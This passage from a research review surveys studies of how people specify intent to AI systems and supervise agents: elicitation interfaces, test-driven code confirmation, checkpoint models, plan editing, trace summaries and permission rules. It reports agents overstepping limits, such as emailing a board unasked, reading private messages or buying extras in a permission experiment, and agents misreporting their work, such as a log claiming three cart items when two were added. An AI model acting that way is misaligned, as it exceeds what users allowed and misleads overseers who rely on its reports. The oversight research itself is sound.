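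Part of the reason is that GPT-4o met some requirements without being asked and ignored others that people had stated. It wrote Connect4 as either a plain-text or a graphical game, and the plain-text version always announced whose turn it was. Six participants who got the graphical version had correctly asked for that announcement, but only one received it. With o3-mini, a newer model, outputs followed the requirements more closely, and the trained group's overall gain grew from 19 to 23 points. Both models are now old, but this change suggests that stating what you want becomes more worthwhile as models improve.

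Automatically rewriting prompts was a poor substitute for training. A popular prompt optimiser raised the comparison group's gain to 7.3 points. It often added requirements that anyone might guess, such as a message for a tied game. But it never added the instruction to cross out the winning cells to any of the 51 prompts that lacked it, because nothing in those prompts hinted at it. It also changed lettered lists to numbered ones for four of the five participants who had asked for letters.

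The comparison group had no tutor with a reference list, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of focusing on requirements from the benefit of good feedback. Trained participants also spent longer on the final test (19 minutes against 14) and wrote longer prompts. Like the people who reproduced images in the study by Vafa and colleagues, they could see the finished product, so they only had to notice its requirements and put them into words. That is easier than working out what you want without an example. Even so, the best score after training was 63%.

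### Asking questions with pictures

Training leaves the user to think of everything. The system described in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* instead asks about what the user has left out, and it does so with pictures, on the theory that people can recognise what they like more easily than they can describe it. It works as follows:

1. The user types a short request, such as "an app icon for hiking", and a language model lists the features it specifies.
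2. The language model proposes other features that might matter, each with several possible values. It also imagines many complete versions of what this user might want, which gives a rough probability for each value.
3. The system picks the question with the highest expected value and illustrates each answer with a generated picture. The pictures share a seed, and their prompts differ only in the feature in question.
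4. The user clicks on a picture or chooses "Other" and types an answer. The answer joins a visible list of requirements, which the user can edit.
5. After as many questions as the user likes, the language model writes a prompt that includes the whole list and suits the particular image generator. The user can then look at the picture and answer more questions.

The formula in step 3 multiplies how much a feature matters by how uncertain the system is about the answer:

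value of a question = importance × (−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of each answer. The sum is Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, which is zero when one answer is certain and largest when all are equally likely. With invented numbers, and logarithms to base 2, three questions about the hiking icon might compare like this:

| Question | Predicted answers | Uncertainty | Importance | Value |
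|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain, boots, backpack or trail? | 25% each | 2.00 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| Drawing or photograph? | 90% and 10% | 0.47 | 1.0 | 0.47 |
| Which of four border colours? | 25% each | 2.00 | 0.1 | 0.20 |

The system would ask about the mountain before the border, which seems right. Its weakness is that the probabilities come from a language model's estimate of what people usually want. If the model assigns a 99% probability to an icon being a drawing, the question has almost no value and the system will probably never ask it. The rare user who wants a photograph then has to think to say so. The prompt optimiser missed the same kind of unusual requirement.

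The researchers first tested the system with simulated users who knew the target. On 29 professional design tasks, they used DreamSim to measure how similar the generated picture was to a reference picture. Similarity was 0.554 for the original prompt and 0.557 after automatic rewriting. It reached 0.611 when a language model asked questions freely, and 0.621 with the formula. Most of the gain therefore came from asking questions. The formula mainly made similarity rise faster in the early rounds.

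They then recruited 128 people, who each came up with an idea in an assigned category, such as a poster or a dream room. Half wrote and revised prompts as usual, and half answered the system's questions, for up to 15 minutes. People who answered questions rated the system 19.8% higher on a questionnaire about alignment. They also generated fewer images before they were satisfied, an average of 4.88 compared with 8.06, and reported no more mental effort.

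The saving in images is partly due to the researchers not counting the pictures shown with the questions. Participants answered about ten or eleven questions each, with several pictures per question, so they may well have looked at more pictures than the people who wrote prompts. They also rated only 53% of the questions as useful.

### What the alignment questionnaire measures

The questionnaire has a pair of statements for each of the three gaps in the theory of envisioning, plus a pair for envisioning as a whole. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 7, and the researchers reversed the scores of the unfavourable statements. The statements below are paraphrases.

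| Part | Favourable statement | Unfavourable statement | Wrote prompts | Answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | It helped me work out how to get the best image | It led me away from my aim, and the image didn't match | 4.45 | 5.48 |
| Instruction gap | It helped me give the right input | Its interpretation of my input disappointed me | 5.09 | 5.85 |
| Intentionality gap | It helped me clarify what I wanted | I was unsure how to get closer to my intention | 3.88 | 4.91 |
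| Envisioning overall | It made me think of more possible images | It made alternatives harder to imagine | 4.81 | 5.59 |

The 19.8% is the increase in the sum of the four scores, from 18.23 to 21.84 out of 28. Only one of the eight statements is directly about whether the image matched what the person wanted, and it also covers being led astray. Most of the others are about whether the system helped. A system that asks questions will tend to do well on a statement like "The system helped me clarify what I wanted", because asking questions looks like helping to clarify, even if the image is no better. The last pair is about the range of images rather than their fit, and someone with a firm idea might have no use for a wider range.

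The study gives good evidence that people felt better supported, but weaker evidence that they got better pictures. The tests with simulated users partly address this gap because they compared pictures with a target, but a simulated user who knows the target doesn't have to work out what they want.

The researchers wrote their own questionnaire because there was no standardised measure, and without one it is hard to combine results across studies. A 19.8% gain on this questionnaire cannot be compared with a one-point gain on another. A shared measure could begin with a few statements about the output alone, such as "This is the picture I wanted", which participants would rate again a day later, when the pleasure of a helpful interview has worn off. Ratings of help and control would then need separate scales.

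### Filling in fields

In *Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave designers of apps and websites a form with fields at four levels: the product (who it is for and why it exists), its overall style, what each screen does, and single components such as buttons. Designers can fill in only the fields they care about, or write a paragraph that GPT-5 sorts into the fields. After another model has built the screen, GPT-5 can list the design choices in it, including those the designer didn't ask for. The system also points out conflicts, such as between "minimalist" and "information-dense".

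Fourteen practitioners used both this system and a chat interface with the same underlying generator. Their average rating for matching their goal rose from 4.86 out of 7 with chat to 5.64 with the fields. This was the smallest of the ten improvements the study reports and the least certain statistically (p = 0.045), and it wouldn't be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing ten ratings. The rating for thinking the design through rose from 3.93 to 6.14, and the rating for control over the system rose from 3.86 to 5.64.

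Nobody scored the screens themselves, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that differences in the designs remain to be validated. In half of the tasks, participants worked from detailed written requirements, so an independent judge could have counted how many each screen met.

The interviews suggest that the fields may have improved participants' actual control by letting them make limited edits. Five participants complained that the chat interface changed things they had not mentioned. One asked for a change at the top of the screen and found that the button colours at the bottom had changed too. With the fields, the system passes the generator the exact value that changed, along with the existing code to preserve, and nine participants valued being able to make such limited edits. But the generator still rebuilds the whole screen each time and sometimes alters parts it should have left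 alone. Counting the unrequested changes under each interface would show how much the fields help. Some participants also found that long descriptions "thinned out" when the system sorted them into categories, so the fields can lose intent too.

### Confirming examples of what a program should do

Programs allow a stricter check, because a user can say exactly what a program should return for a given input. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, uses the request to remove duplicates from a list of whole numbers. A typical language model answers with something like this:

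```python
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))
```

For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this function returns [1, 2, 3, 4], keeping one copy of each number. But the user may have wanted to drop every number that occurs more than once, which would give [1, 3, 4]. Before showing any code, the system can ask whether the answer for this list should be [1, 3, 4]. If the user says yes, the system saves that answer as a confirmed test. The function above fails the test, so the system discards it, along with any other version that keeps one copy of each repeated number. The user doesn't need to have noticed the ambiguity or to read any code. Asking about [1, 2, 3] wouldn't have helped, since both interpretations leave that list unchanged.

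*Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, a research system that automatically looks for useful questions to ask the user. A language model writes several versions of the program and several tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every version. It then shows the user the test that splits the versions most evenly between passing and failing. Each test's score is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger. With five versions, a test that two pass and three fail scores 0.67, and a test that all five pass scores 0. The user answers yes, no or "undefined" to whether the test matches what they want, and TiCoder drops the versions that contradict the answer. The approved tests stay with the program and can catch later changes that break it.

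Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, asked 15 programmers to find the correct program among five suggestions, or say that there was none. With a plain list of suggestions, the programmers judged correctly 40% of the time. When they first accepted or rejected two proposed tests, they judged correctly 84% of the time and reported less mental effort. When they had to supply the expected output themselves, they judged correctly 64% of the time, which is not a statistically significant improvement over the plain list.

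These figures measure right and wrong answers, unlike the ratings of images and screens. But each percentage is based on only about 15 attempts, and TiCoder had already removed one or two wrong programs for anyone who answered correctly, which also made lucky guesses more likely. The researchers gave participants a description of what the program should do, so the study shows that people can use tests to recognise code that fits an intent they have been given.

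One of its tasks asked for the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the right answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 proposed accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might not have caught the mistake if the system had proposed 3. A wrong answer from the user makes TiCoder discard every correct program. Users also have to reject proposals fairly often. In the 2022 tests on two collections of short programming problems, the first proposed test matched the intent for only 61% of problems in one and 73% in the other.

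### Formal conditions are harder to confirm

A test covers one input. A *postcondition* is a rule that must hold for every output, so confirming a single rule could in principle replace confirming many examples. For the user who wants repeated numbers gone entirely, Lahiri gives two rules:

- **Rule A:** every number in the result occurs exactly once in the original list.
- **Rule B:** every number that occurs exactly once in the original list is in the result.

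Lahiri judges such rules by two properties. A *sound* rule accepts all correct outputs, and a *complete* one rejects all incorrect ones. To estimate completeness, a program takes a correct output, alters it in various ways, and counts how many of the altered versions the rule rejects. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], where the correct output is [1, 3, 4], four alterations give:

| Altered output | Rule A alone | Rules A and B |
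|---|---|---|
| [ ] (an empty list) | Accepts | Rejects |
| [1, 3] | Accepts | Rejects |
| [1, 2, 3, 4] | Rejects | Rejects |
| [1, 1, 3, 4] | Accepts | Accepts |
| Completeness | 25% | 75% |

Rule A alone accepts an empty list because it has no numbers that could break the rule. The two rules together accept [1, 1, 3, 4], so a program could satisfy both and still return a duplicate. If a published example can have this gap, users will miss similar ones. The estimate also depends on which alterations someone thinks of, since the two rules would have scored 100% without the last row.

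In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) measured how well people spot such errors. They showed 86 programmers short functions with postconditions that a language model had written, and asked whether each postcondition correctly described the function. Participants correctly judged 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what guessing would produce. Their confidence was around 4 out of 5 in both cases.

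Explanations in plain English did not help overall. People given poor explanations judged less accurately than people given good ones, yet felt more confident than people given none. The postconditions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are old models. Newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, but that doesn't make the remaining mistakes easier to see. Participants could also compare each postcondition with the code, whereas a user confirming an intention has only the intention.

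This is a serious problem for designs that rely on the user's approval, because Lahiri sees the user as the only final authority on whether a specification is right. Formal verification can prove that a program satisfies a rule, but not that anyone wanted that rule. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) reports cases in which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a postcondition that was too weak. The program still passed formal verification, and only tests revealed the problem. In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026), additional automatically generated tests likewise exposed wrong conditions that would otherwise have passed.

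It would be better for the user to confirm concrete examples and for a program to check the general rules against them. It isn't clear how many examples the user would need to confirm. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, suggests comparing asking the user a few targeted questions with having them approve every test, to see how many interruptions it takes to prevent a misunderstanding.

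### Specifying after the first result

Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, apply the idea to agents that work on whole programs. Their assistant, Aporia, asks yes-or-no questions about the design, five at a time, and gives an argument for each answer. It keeps the user's answers in an editable list and writes a set of tests for each one. In their illustration, Aporia asks a man building a website for conference papers whether authors should know who reviewed their work. The question reminds him that reviewers shouldn't know who the authors are either, and he adds that to his answer. An ordinary planning agent might have made the decision in the middle of a long document that he approved without reading closely.

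Fourteen programmers added features to existing software with both Aporia and an ordinary planning agent. With Aporia, their understanding of the new feature matched the actual code more closely. Accurate understanding is better evidence of control than a rating of how much control people felt, because someone who misunderstands a program can't foresee what it will do. The result doesn't show that the program was closer to what they wanted. Design decisions also don't limit what an agent may do while it works. Setting those limits requires standing permission rules.

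Questions can also help people form preferences they didn't have before. One participant in the picture study said, "The question about lighting made me realize I cared about that." If the system had asked the manager whether to mention the supplier dispute, she might have decided then. But she might have said yes and changed her mind only after reading how it sounded. Kasibatla and colleagues therefore conclude that early questions need to be combined with ways to revise decisions later in development.

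In practice, people mix answering questions with generating images. One participant in the picture study described a bedroom in 21 words and generated an image, then generated five more, answering questions between them, as the prompt grew to 160 words. The participant added the pastel murals, pop art and stone fireplace surround after the first image.

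## Experiments on checking and correcting delegated agents

The manager could have stopped her agent from emailing the board if it had paused before sending, or if she had been watching. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) tried nine agents and found that most ran to the end without asking whether their work so far was right. (Zou and colleagues, who tested interruptions, are a different group.) Some agents paused, but only when they couldn't continue, for example because they needed a password. If an agent doesn't stop for a check, the user has to find any mistake in the finished job, and fixing it can mean repeating most of the work.

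### When to interrupt the agent

Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks, such as planning a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most of the 40 runs followed the same cycle:

1. **Confirm.** The user compares the result with what they expected.
2. **Diagnose.** If it looks wrong, they read through the agent's steps from the beginning until they find the first bad one.
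3. **Correct.** They tell the agent what it should have done.
4. **Redo.** The agent repeats that step and everything after it.

Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. Checking every step didn't appeal to participants either, and one said they would rather do the job themselves.

The researchers turned this cycle into a model that decides when the agent should stop and ask. Suppose the user knows that everything up to some step is right, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time from there to the end of the job is

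check + P(no mistake) × R(j) + Σ P(first mistake at step m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + R(m − 1)]

Here R(j) is the shortest expected time from step j to the end, given that everything up to j is right. The sum covers every step since the last check. The model works backwards from the final step, which always has a check, and selects for each earlier step the next checkpoint that minimizes the total.

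A small example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. An agent performs six steps of 20 seconds each. A check takes the user 10 seconds, and diagnosis takes 3 seconds per step. For simplicity, the agent makes no more mistakes once corrected, and the example omits the time it takes to type the correction, which is the same under every schedule. The table gives the seconds that checking and repair add to the agent's first run.

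| First mistake | Check at the end only | Checks after steps 3 and 6 | Check after every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 143 | 93 | 93 |
| Step 2 | 126 | 76 | 93 |
| Step 3 | 109 | 59 | 93 |
| Step 4 | 92 | 93 | 93 |
| Step 5 | 75 | 76 | 93 |
| Step 6 | 58 | 59 | 93 |
| None | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| **Average if each step is right 90% of the time** | **55** | **47** | **75** |
| **Average if each step is right 99% of the time** | **15** | **23** | **62** |

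With a single check at the end, a mistake in step 1 takes 143 seconds to find and fix: 10 to notice it, 3 to diagnose it, 120 to redo all six steps and 10 to check again. Adding a check halfway saves 50 seconds if the mistake comes early, makes almost no difference if it comes late, and adds 10 seconds if there is no mistake. The extra check is worthwhile at 90% reliability but not at 99%.

The real model also allows for repeated mistakes and for steps that differ in reliability. In a simulated image-editing task of 16 steps, it placed a check after nearly every step when reliability was 70% or lower, and a single check at the end when it was 99%. If a few steps were much less reliable than the rest, the model placed the checks around them. This work relied on benchmarks in which agents completed about 30% of multi-step tasks. Agents have improved since then, so the model would now place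 fewer checks in the same job. But people also give agents longer jobs, in which an early mistake spoils more work.

To test the model, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise a simulated agent on online shopping, image editing and the cooking game Overcooked. Each person did each kind of task once with the model's checkpoints and once with a check only at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. The saving depended on where the mistake was, much as in the example. Checkpoints cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Each check was also 38% shorter on average, because users only had to consider the most recent steps.

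The 13.54% figure is probably too high for ordinary use, because every run in the comparison contained a planted mistake. At the error rates used in the model, about a third of runs would have had no mistakes, and an extra check in those runs would only add time. The exact placement of checks may not matter much, since in further simulations the model's schedule was only slightly faster than randomly placed checks at the best frequency. One short session also can't show whether people start to approve checks out of habit, though logs of deployed products could.

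Time is also the wrong measure for some mistakes. The manager's agent takes only a second or two to send an email, so a model that counts only seconds would treat a wrongly sent email as easy to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions of the model account for harms other than lost time and always require a check before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is. A standing rule against sending email could serve the same purpose, and other experiments compare such rules with having a person approve each action.

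The model also assumes that a user who checks will find any mistake. In five of the 40 runs in the early study, participants failed to identify a mistake. Three of these runs were in Overcooked, where participants saw that the result was wrong but expected the agent to correct itself later.

### Checking the plan before it runs

If early mistakes do the most damage, the best time to check should be before the agent acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, including changing currency, paying a credit card bill and planning a trip to Japan. An agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a step-by-step plan for each task and carried it out in a simulation. One group could edit the plans, another could approve or change each action during execution, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Three of the six original plans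 were flawed.

Participants said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome. Trust counted as *calibrated* if the person trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. Average calibration was about 50% in every group, the same score someone would get by trusting all six plans. In the two groups that could not edit plans, between 79% and 97% of participants trusted each flawed plan and between 81% and 97% trusted each sound one, so people apparently could not tell flawed plans from sound ones.

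The currency task is the clearest case. The user wanted two transactions, but the plan put both into one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it always left one out. In the groups that could not edit the plan, the task never succeeded, yet at least 80% of participants trusted the plan. The calibration score is less fair for the credit card task. That plan counted as flawed but still produced the right result in 78% of fully automatic runs, so trusting it was not unreasonable.

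Letting people edit the plans helped little overall. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. Success on the currency task rose from zero to between 10% and 13%. But plans that were already sound got worse on average, and success on a simple alarm-setting task fell from 95% to 75% when the agent ran the edited plan automatically. People given editing tools in an experiment may feel they ought to use them.

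Supervising the execution helped mainly with the trip to Japan. The plan for it was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Success rose from 6% to 23% when users could step in. Across all six tasks, the groups' success rates ranged from 47% to 56% and did not differ significantly. Both kinds of involvement made the work more demanding.

GPT-3.5-turbo is several generations old, and a current agent would be much less likely to drop half of a request, so these success rates are weak evidence about agents today. The finding about trust may stay relevant longer, because a better model writes fewer flawed plans, but those it does write may look even more convincing. He and colleagues measured trust and success, but they set both the tasks and the correct actions, so the study can't show whether editing helps people whose wishes differ from what a planner would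 assume, which is where editing should be most useful.

### Reading a record of the agent's steps

After an agent finishes, the user can look through its *trace*, a record of its plan, actions and explanations, often with screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of how well people find errors using traces, each with 12 participants. The studies used Magentic-UI, a research agent from Microsoft that works in a web browser. All the participants worked at a large technology company and knew about agents, so most users would probably do worse.

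In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could follow and redirect its work. Excluding runs that hit technical problems or ran out of time, the final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online cart, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts to calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six users noticed the estimate, and none of those three then got the right answer. In the failed pizza run, the log incorrectly recorded that the agent had added three items to the cart, which contained only two. The participant read the log and believed it.

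Participants found the trace long and repetitive. For the second study, the researchers therefore prepared three kinds of summary by hand:

- A *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A *citation summary* explained the answer in text, with links to screenshots.
- A *specification summary* listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

Participants then judged whether finished answers were right. When an answer was wrong, they said so 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the citation summary and 65% with the specification summary. Each kind of summary came with different questions, so differences in question difficulty may explain part of the gap.

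People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process seemed reasonable, which is similar to the misplaced trust in plausible plans. One wrote that they would have followed a similar process. But an agent can go to the right website, open the right page and still misread a price. Such mistakes were especially hard to see in the flowchart, which left out most detail about how the agent carried out each step.

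The third study tested an interface that combined the specification summary with the full trace and linked each requirement to its evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half with this interface and half with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary trace and 77.1% with the new interface, or 35 and 37 correct judgements out of 48. The counts in the table are calculated from the published averages.

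| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The new interface did not help participants catch more errors. The two extra correct judgements came from right answers that they no longer rejected. Participants seemed to find errors faster, but the sample is so small that the true effect could be zero.

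The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so doubt was a useful reason to look again. With the new interface, they were about equally sure of both. This result is also uncertain because it is based on 11 missed errors in each condition.

The green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed, because the researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent's trace showed it as met, even if it wasn't. A real product that relies on the agent's report of its own work would have the same weakness. A separate program that checked each requirement against the website might avoid it, but the study didn't test one. Participants could also use a browser, and many redid the task themselves. They probably wouldn't do this every day, since it defeats the purpose of having an agent.

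### Correcting one step without breaking the rest

A user who finds a mistake still has to decide whether correcting it is worth the risk. In a preliminary study for *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, eight people used an early version of PISTA, the agent that pauses to show its steps, to work out a warehouse's restocking orders. All eight found the ability to correct a single step useful, but five hesitated to use it because they couldn't predict how the later steps would change. Changing one formula in a spreadsheet can alter every total that depends on it, and this version had no way to go back.

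The finished version of PISTA therefore uses *branching*. If a correction affects later steps, the agent redoes those steps in a new copy and keeps the original. The user can switch between the two and compare them, so they no longer need to predict a correction's effects, and they can abandon it if it made things worse. In the later comparison with an ordinary agent, 15 of 16 participants used branching, more than used any other feature.

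PISTA did not clearly improve the finished work. Participants completed 53% of the required subtasks with PISTA and 50% with the ordinary agent. With PISTA, they detected slightly more problems per session (2.12 compared with 1.75), including some that PISTA pointed out. Their instructions were also less than half as long, since they could refer to a single step instead of describing the whole task again. The paper reports that they wrote fewer prompts with PISTA, but it gives two different averages, 3.18 and 2.19, compared with 4.00 for the ordinary agent.

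Participants also gave more detailed explanations of what PISTA had done, which suggests they understood it better and could more easily foresee the effect of a change. But one participant said they felt less need to check thoroughly because they trusted PISTA more. The study relied mainly on participants' own reports of how well they could steer the agent. It could have tested this directly by giving everyone the same mistake to correct, then counting how often the correction worked and how many other cells changed.

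Branching works because a spreadsheet can exist in two versions, but an agent that clicks through websites and desktop programs often can't return to an earlier state. In *PLOVER*, Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026) built an agent for this setting that keeps its plan visible and treats completed steps as fixed. When the user corrects it, the agent proposes changes only to the remaining steps, shows them beside the current plan and waits for approval. This protects completed work. But if a completed step was wrong, the agent has to add another step to undo it, which is impossible for some actions, such as sending an email.

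Users of Plover can type a correction, edit the plan or draw on a screenshot to show the agent where to click. All six people who tried an early version found drawing more precise than words for pointing at something on the screen, but several weren't sure how a drawing would affect the plan. One mistook a proposed replacement plan for a list of additions to the existing one. Showing people a plan helps them predict the result of a correction only if they can tell what has changed.

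To see how many failures a user could repair, the researchers took 38 computer tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had previously failed. Plover first attempted them without help and did not fully complete 26. It then retried those 26 with a person correcting it. Results improved in 23, and 17 of these fully succeeded, with an average of 2.04 interventions per task. Most corrections took well under a minute.

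The paper's first author made the corrections, so Venkatesan and colleagues present the result as an upper limit on what users could achieve. Even that limit may overstate how much the corrections helped, because a second attempt can succeed by luck. Plover had already completed 12 of the 38 previously failed tasks without help. Rerunning the other 26 without corrections would have shown how many needed a person's help.

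Three tasks did not improve. In two of them, a bad plan had led the agent off course early on. By the time anyone stepped in, the mistake had spread through several dependent steps, and each correction fixed only part of it. Users tend not to notice flawed plans beforehand, and they may not be able to repair the damage later.

Plover also stops itself when it keeps repeating the same actions and the screen hardly changes. It then marks the step as failed and proposes another approach, which resolved nine of the failures. This works for an agent that is visibly stuck, but it would not have helped the manager, whose agent sent the email without difficulty.

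### Users who change their standard while checking

These experiments mostly treat checking as comparing the agent's work with a fixed goal. In the first Magentic-UI study, however, participants often changed their goals. Some added dishes to an order after seeing the menu, or asked for a different format after seeing the finished file. When a restaurant's website caused trouble, one asked for a table comparing several vendors instead. Another noticed that the agent had found only five of the six tuna recipes and decided that five was probably good enough. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues adjusted their definition of a correct result to match these changes.

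Checking also revealed choices that the request had left open. The aquarium's prices vary from day to day, and of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest and one only weekend prices. The agent had also made inconsistent assumptions about where the family lived. It assumed that they lived outside Washington when it priced the aquarium, where visitors have to tick a box to get the price for Washington residents, but in Washington when it priced a children's museum that lists all its prices on one page. These assumptions seem to have come from the layout of the websites rather than from anything the user had said.

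The new interface may be more useful than its accuracy score suggests. Three participants in the third study disagreed with assumptions the interface listed and would have changed them if the task had been their own. The study could not count this as a benefit, because each question had a single right answer and participants couldn't redirect the agent.

The confirmation model has the same limitation, since it applies only to tasks with clear right and wrong outcomes. In two of the early runs, participants had trouble judging a hotel booking. In one, the agent had chosen a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport connections, which some travellers would prefer. A user who sees that choice early can decide whether price or transport matters more before the agent books anything else around it. The model counts the time saved by catching mistakes sooner, but not by letting users change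 their minds sooner.

To measure both corrections and changes of goal, researchers could ask people to bring their own tasks and write down what they want before the agent starts. At each check, participants would say which of the two they were making, and at the end they would judge the result against the latest version of the goal. If most interventions were changes of goal, more reliable agents would still need to stop and show their work.

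## Experiments that compare forms of control directly

Either a request for approval or a standing rule against sending email could have kept the manager's agent from emailing the board. Few experiments have compared such controls on the same task, and in most of them the researchers set the participants' goals.

### Approving each action or setting rules in advance

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026; not the Yan of Yan and Cheng) compared three ways of giving an agent permission. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's goals, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

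- With *per-action approval*, 34 people allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- With *automatic review*, a model let eight actions through and asked 44 people about the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach.
- With *standing rules*, 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five required actions, such as adding the trip to a calendar, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

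Standing rules sound like the safest arrangement, because the user decides before the agent has proposed anything tempting. They blocked the least overreach.

| | Per-action approval | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 142 of 238 (60%) | 166 of 308 (54%) | 97 of 245 (40%) |
| Requests for approval per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | 96 of 238 (40%) | 142 of 308 (46%) | 133 of 199 (67%) |
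| Time spent on decisions, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automatic review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from per-action approval remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Most required actions went ahead in all three groups, so the groups that blocked more overreach did not do so by refusing everything.

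The standing rules protected people poorly because most of the rules deferred the decision until the assistant asked. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 participants chose it for all four categories. They usually agreed when the assistant asked. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran under standing rules, users had approved 133 at the time, and the other 15 ran automatically because of an "allow" rule.

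Private information is the clearest case. Every attempt to access it that day was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without hindering the task. Ten people chose "never", two chose "allow" and 23 chose "ask". The published counts add up to 70 attempts, of which 36 went ahead. Choosing "ask" was still reasonable, since participants didn't know what the assistant would try to do, and on another day they might have wanted it to look something up in their messages.

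The higher rate of approved overreach among people with standing rules is harder to explain. It may be partly because people who had chosen "never" received no requests, which left a more permissive group to answer them. But that can't explain all of it, because 19 of all 35 people with standing rules let the assistant read their private messages, compared with 12 of 34 with per-action approval. The number of requests doesn't explain it either, because the automatic review group received about as many. People who have just set rules may feel that they have already dealt with the risk. Giving some participants a ready-made set of "ask" rules would show whether setting the rules makes the difference.

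### What the permission experiment can establish

Yan initially assigned people to the three groups at random but later recruited more people for the standing-rules group alone, which limits the comparison. The later recruitment probably didn't create the result, since the differences were larger (25.0 and 19.0 points) among the original 94 people, although only 16 of them had standing rules.

The categories were also very broad. A message to a roommate and a public post about the trip came under the same rule, so "never" would have blocked a useful message and "allow" would have permitted an unwanted post. People might be more willing to commit to a rule like "message the people I name, but never post publicly".

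Two other features made the alternatives look better than they might in a real product. The automatic reviewer flagged all seven cases of overreach, whereas a real one would probably miss some. The standing rules always applied to the right category of action, because the categories were fixed by hand. When Yan tested a language model that sorts real software tools into categories, a simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered. The whole day was also simulated, so nobody's money or private messages were at risk.

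Blocking overreach may not always serve the user's intent. The seven actions counted as overreach because the assigned task didn't call for them, but a user can still want something they didn't ask for. One was a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight. With per-action approval, 30 of 34 people allowed it, presumably because it seemed helpful. Once a user has knowingly approved an action, it is no longer unauthorised, so a low blocking rate can reflect either poor protection or users' willingness to accept extra help.

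Before the simulated day, participants said what they would want the assistant to do in similar cases. Later outcomes matched those answers about 74% of the time with automatic review and 3.3 points less often with standing rules, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two forms of control therefore differed by 14.5 points in how often they blocked overreach, with little detectable difference in how well outcomes matched participants' earlier preferences.

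Those preferences weren't firm, though. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule led the assistant to request approval for an overreach action that the participant had earlier said it should never take. Participants approved 24 of these requests. They may have reconsidered when they saw the details, or they may have clicked "Allow" without much thought. At the end, participants were asked whether each completed action was fine or not what they had wanted. Their answers could help separate these explanations, but the published results don't include them.

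Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, with no reliable differences between groups. A questionnaire alone would have missed how the designs differed in the assistant's uncorrected departures from what participants wanted.

### An adviser, a coach and a delegate

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) compared people's preferred form of control with scores in a bargaining game. The 243 participants played in groups of three. Each player had chips in several colours, and the researchers assigned each player a private value for each colour. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two accepted or declined. If both accepted, the game chose one of them at random to make the trade. Players could all gain, because a chip worth little to one might be worth more to another.

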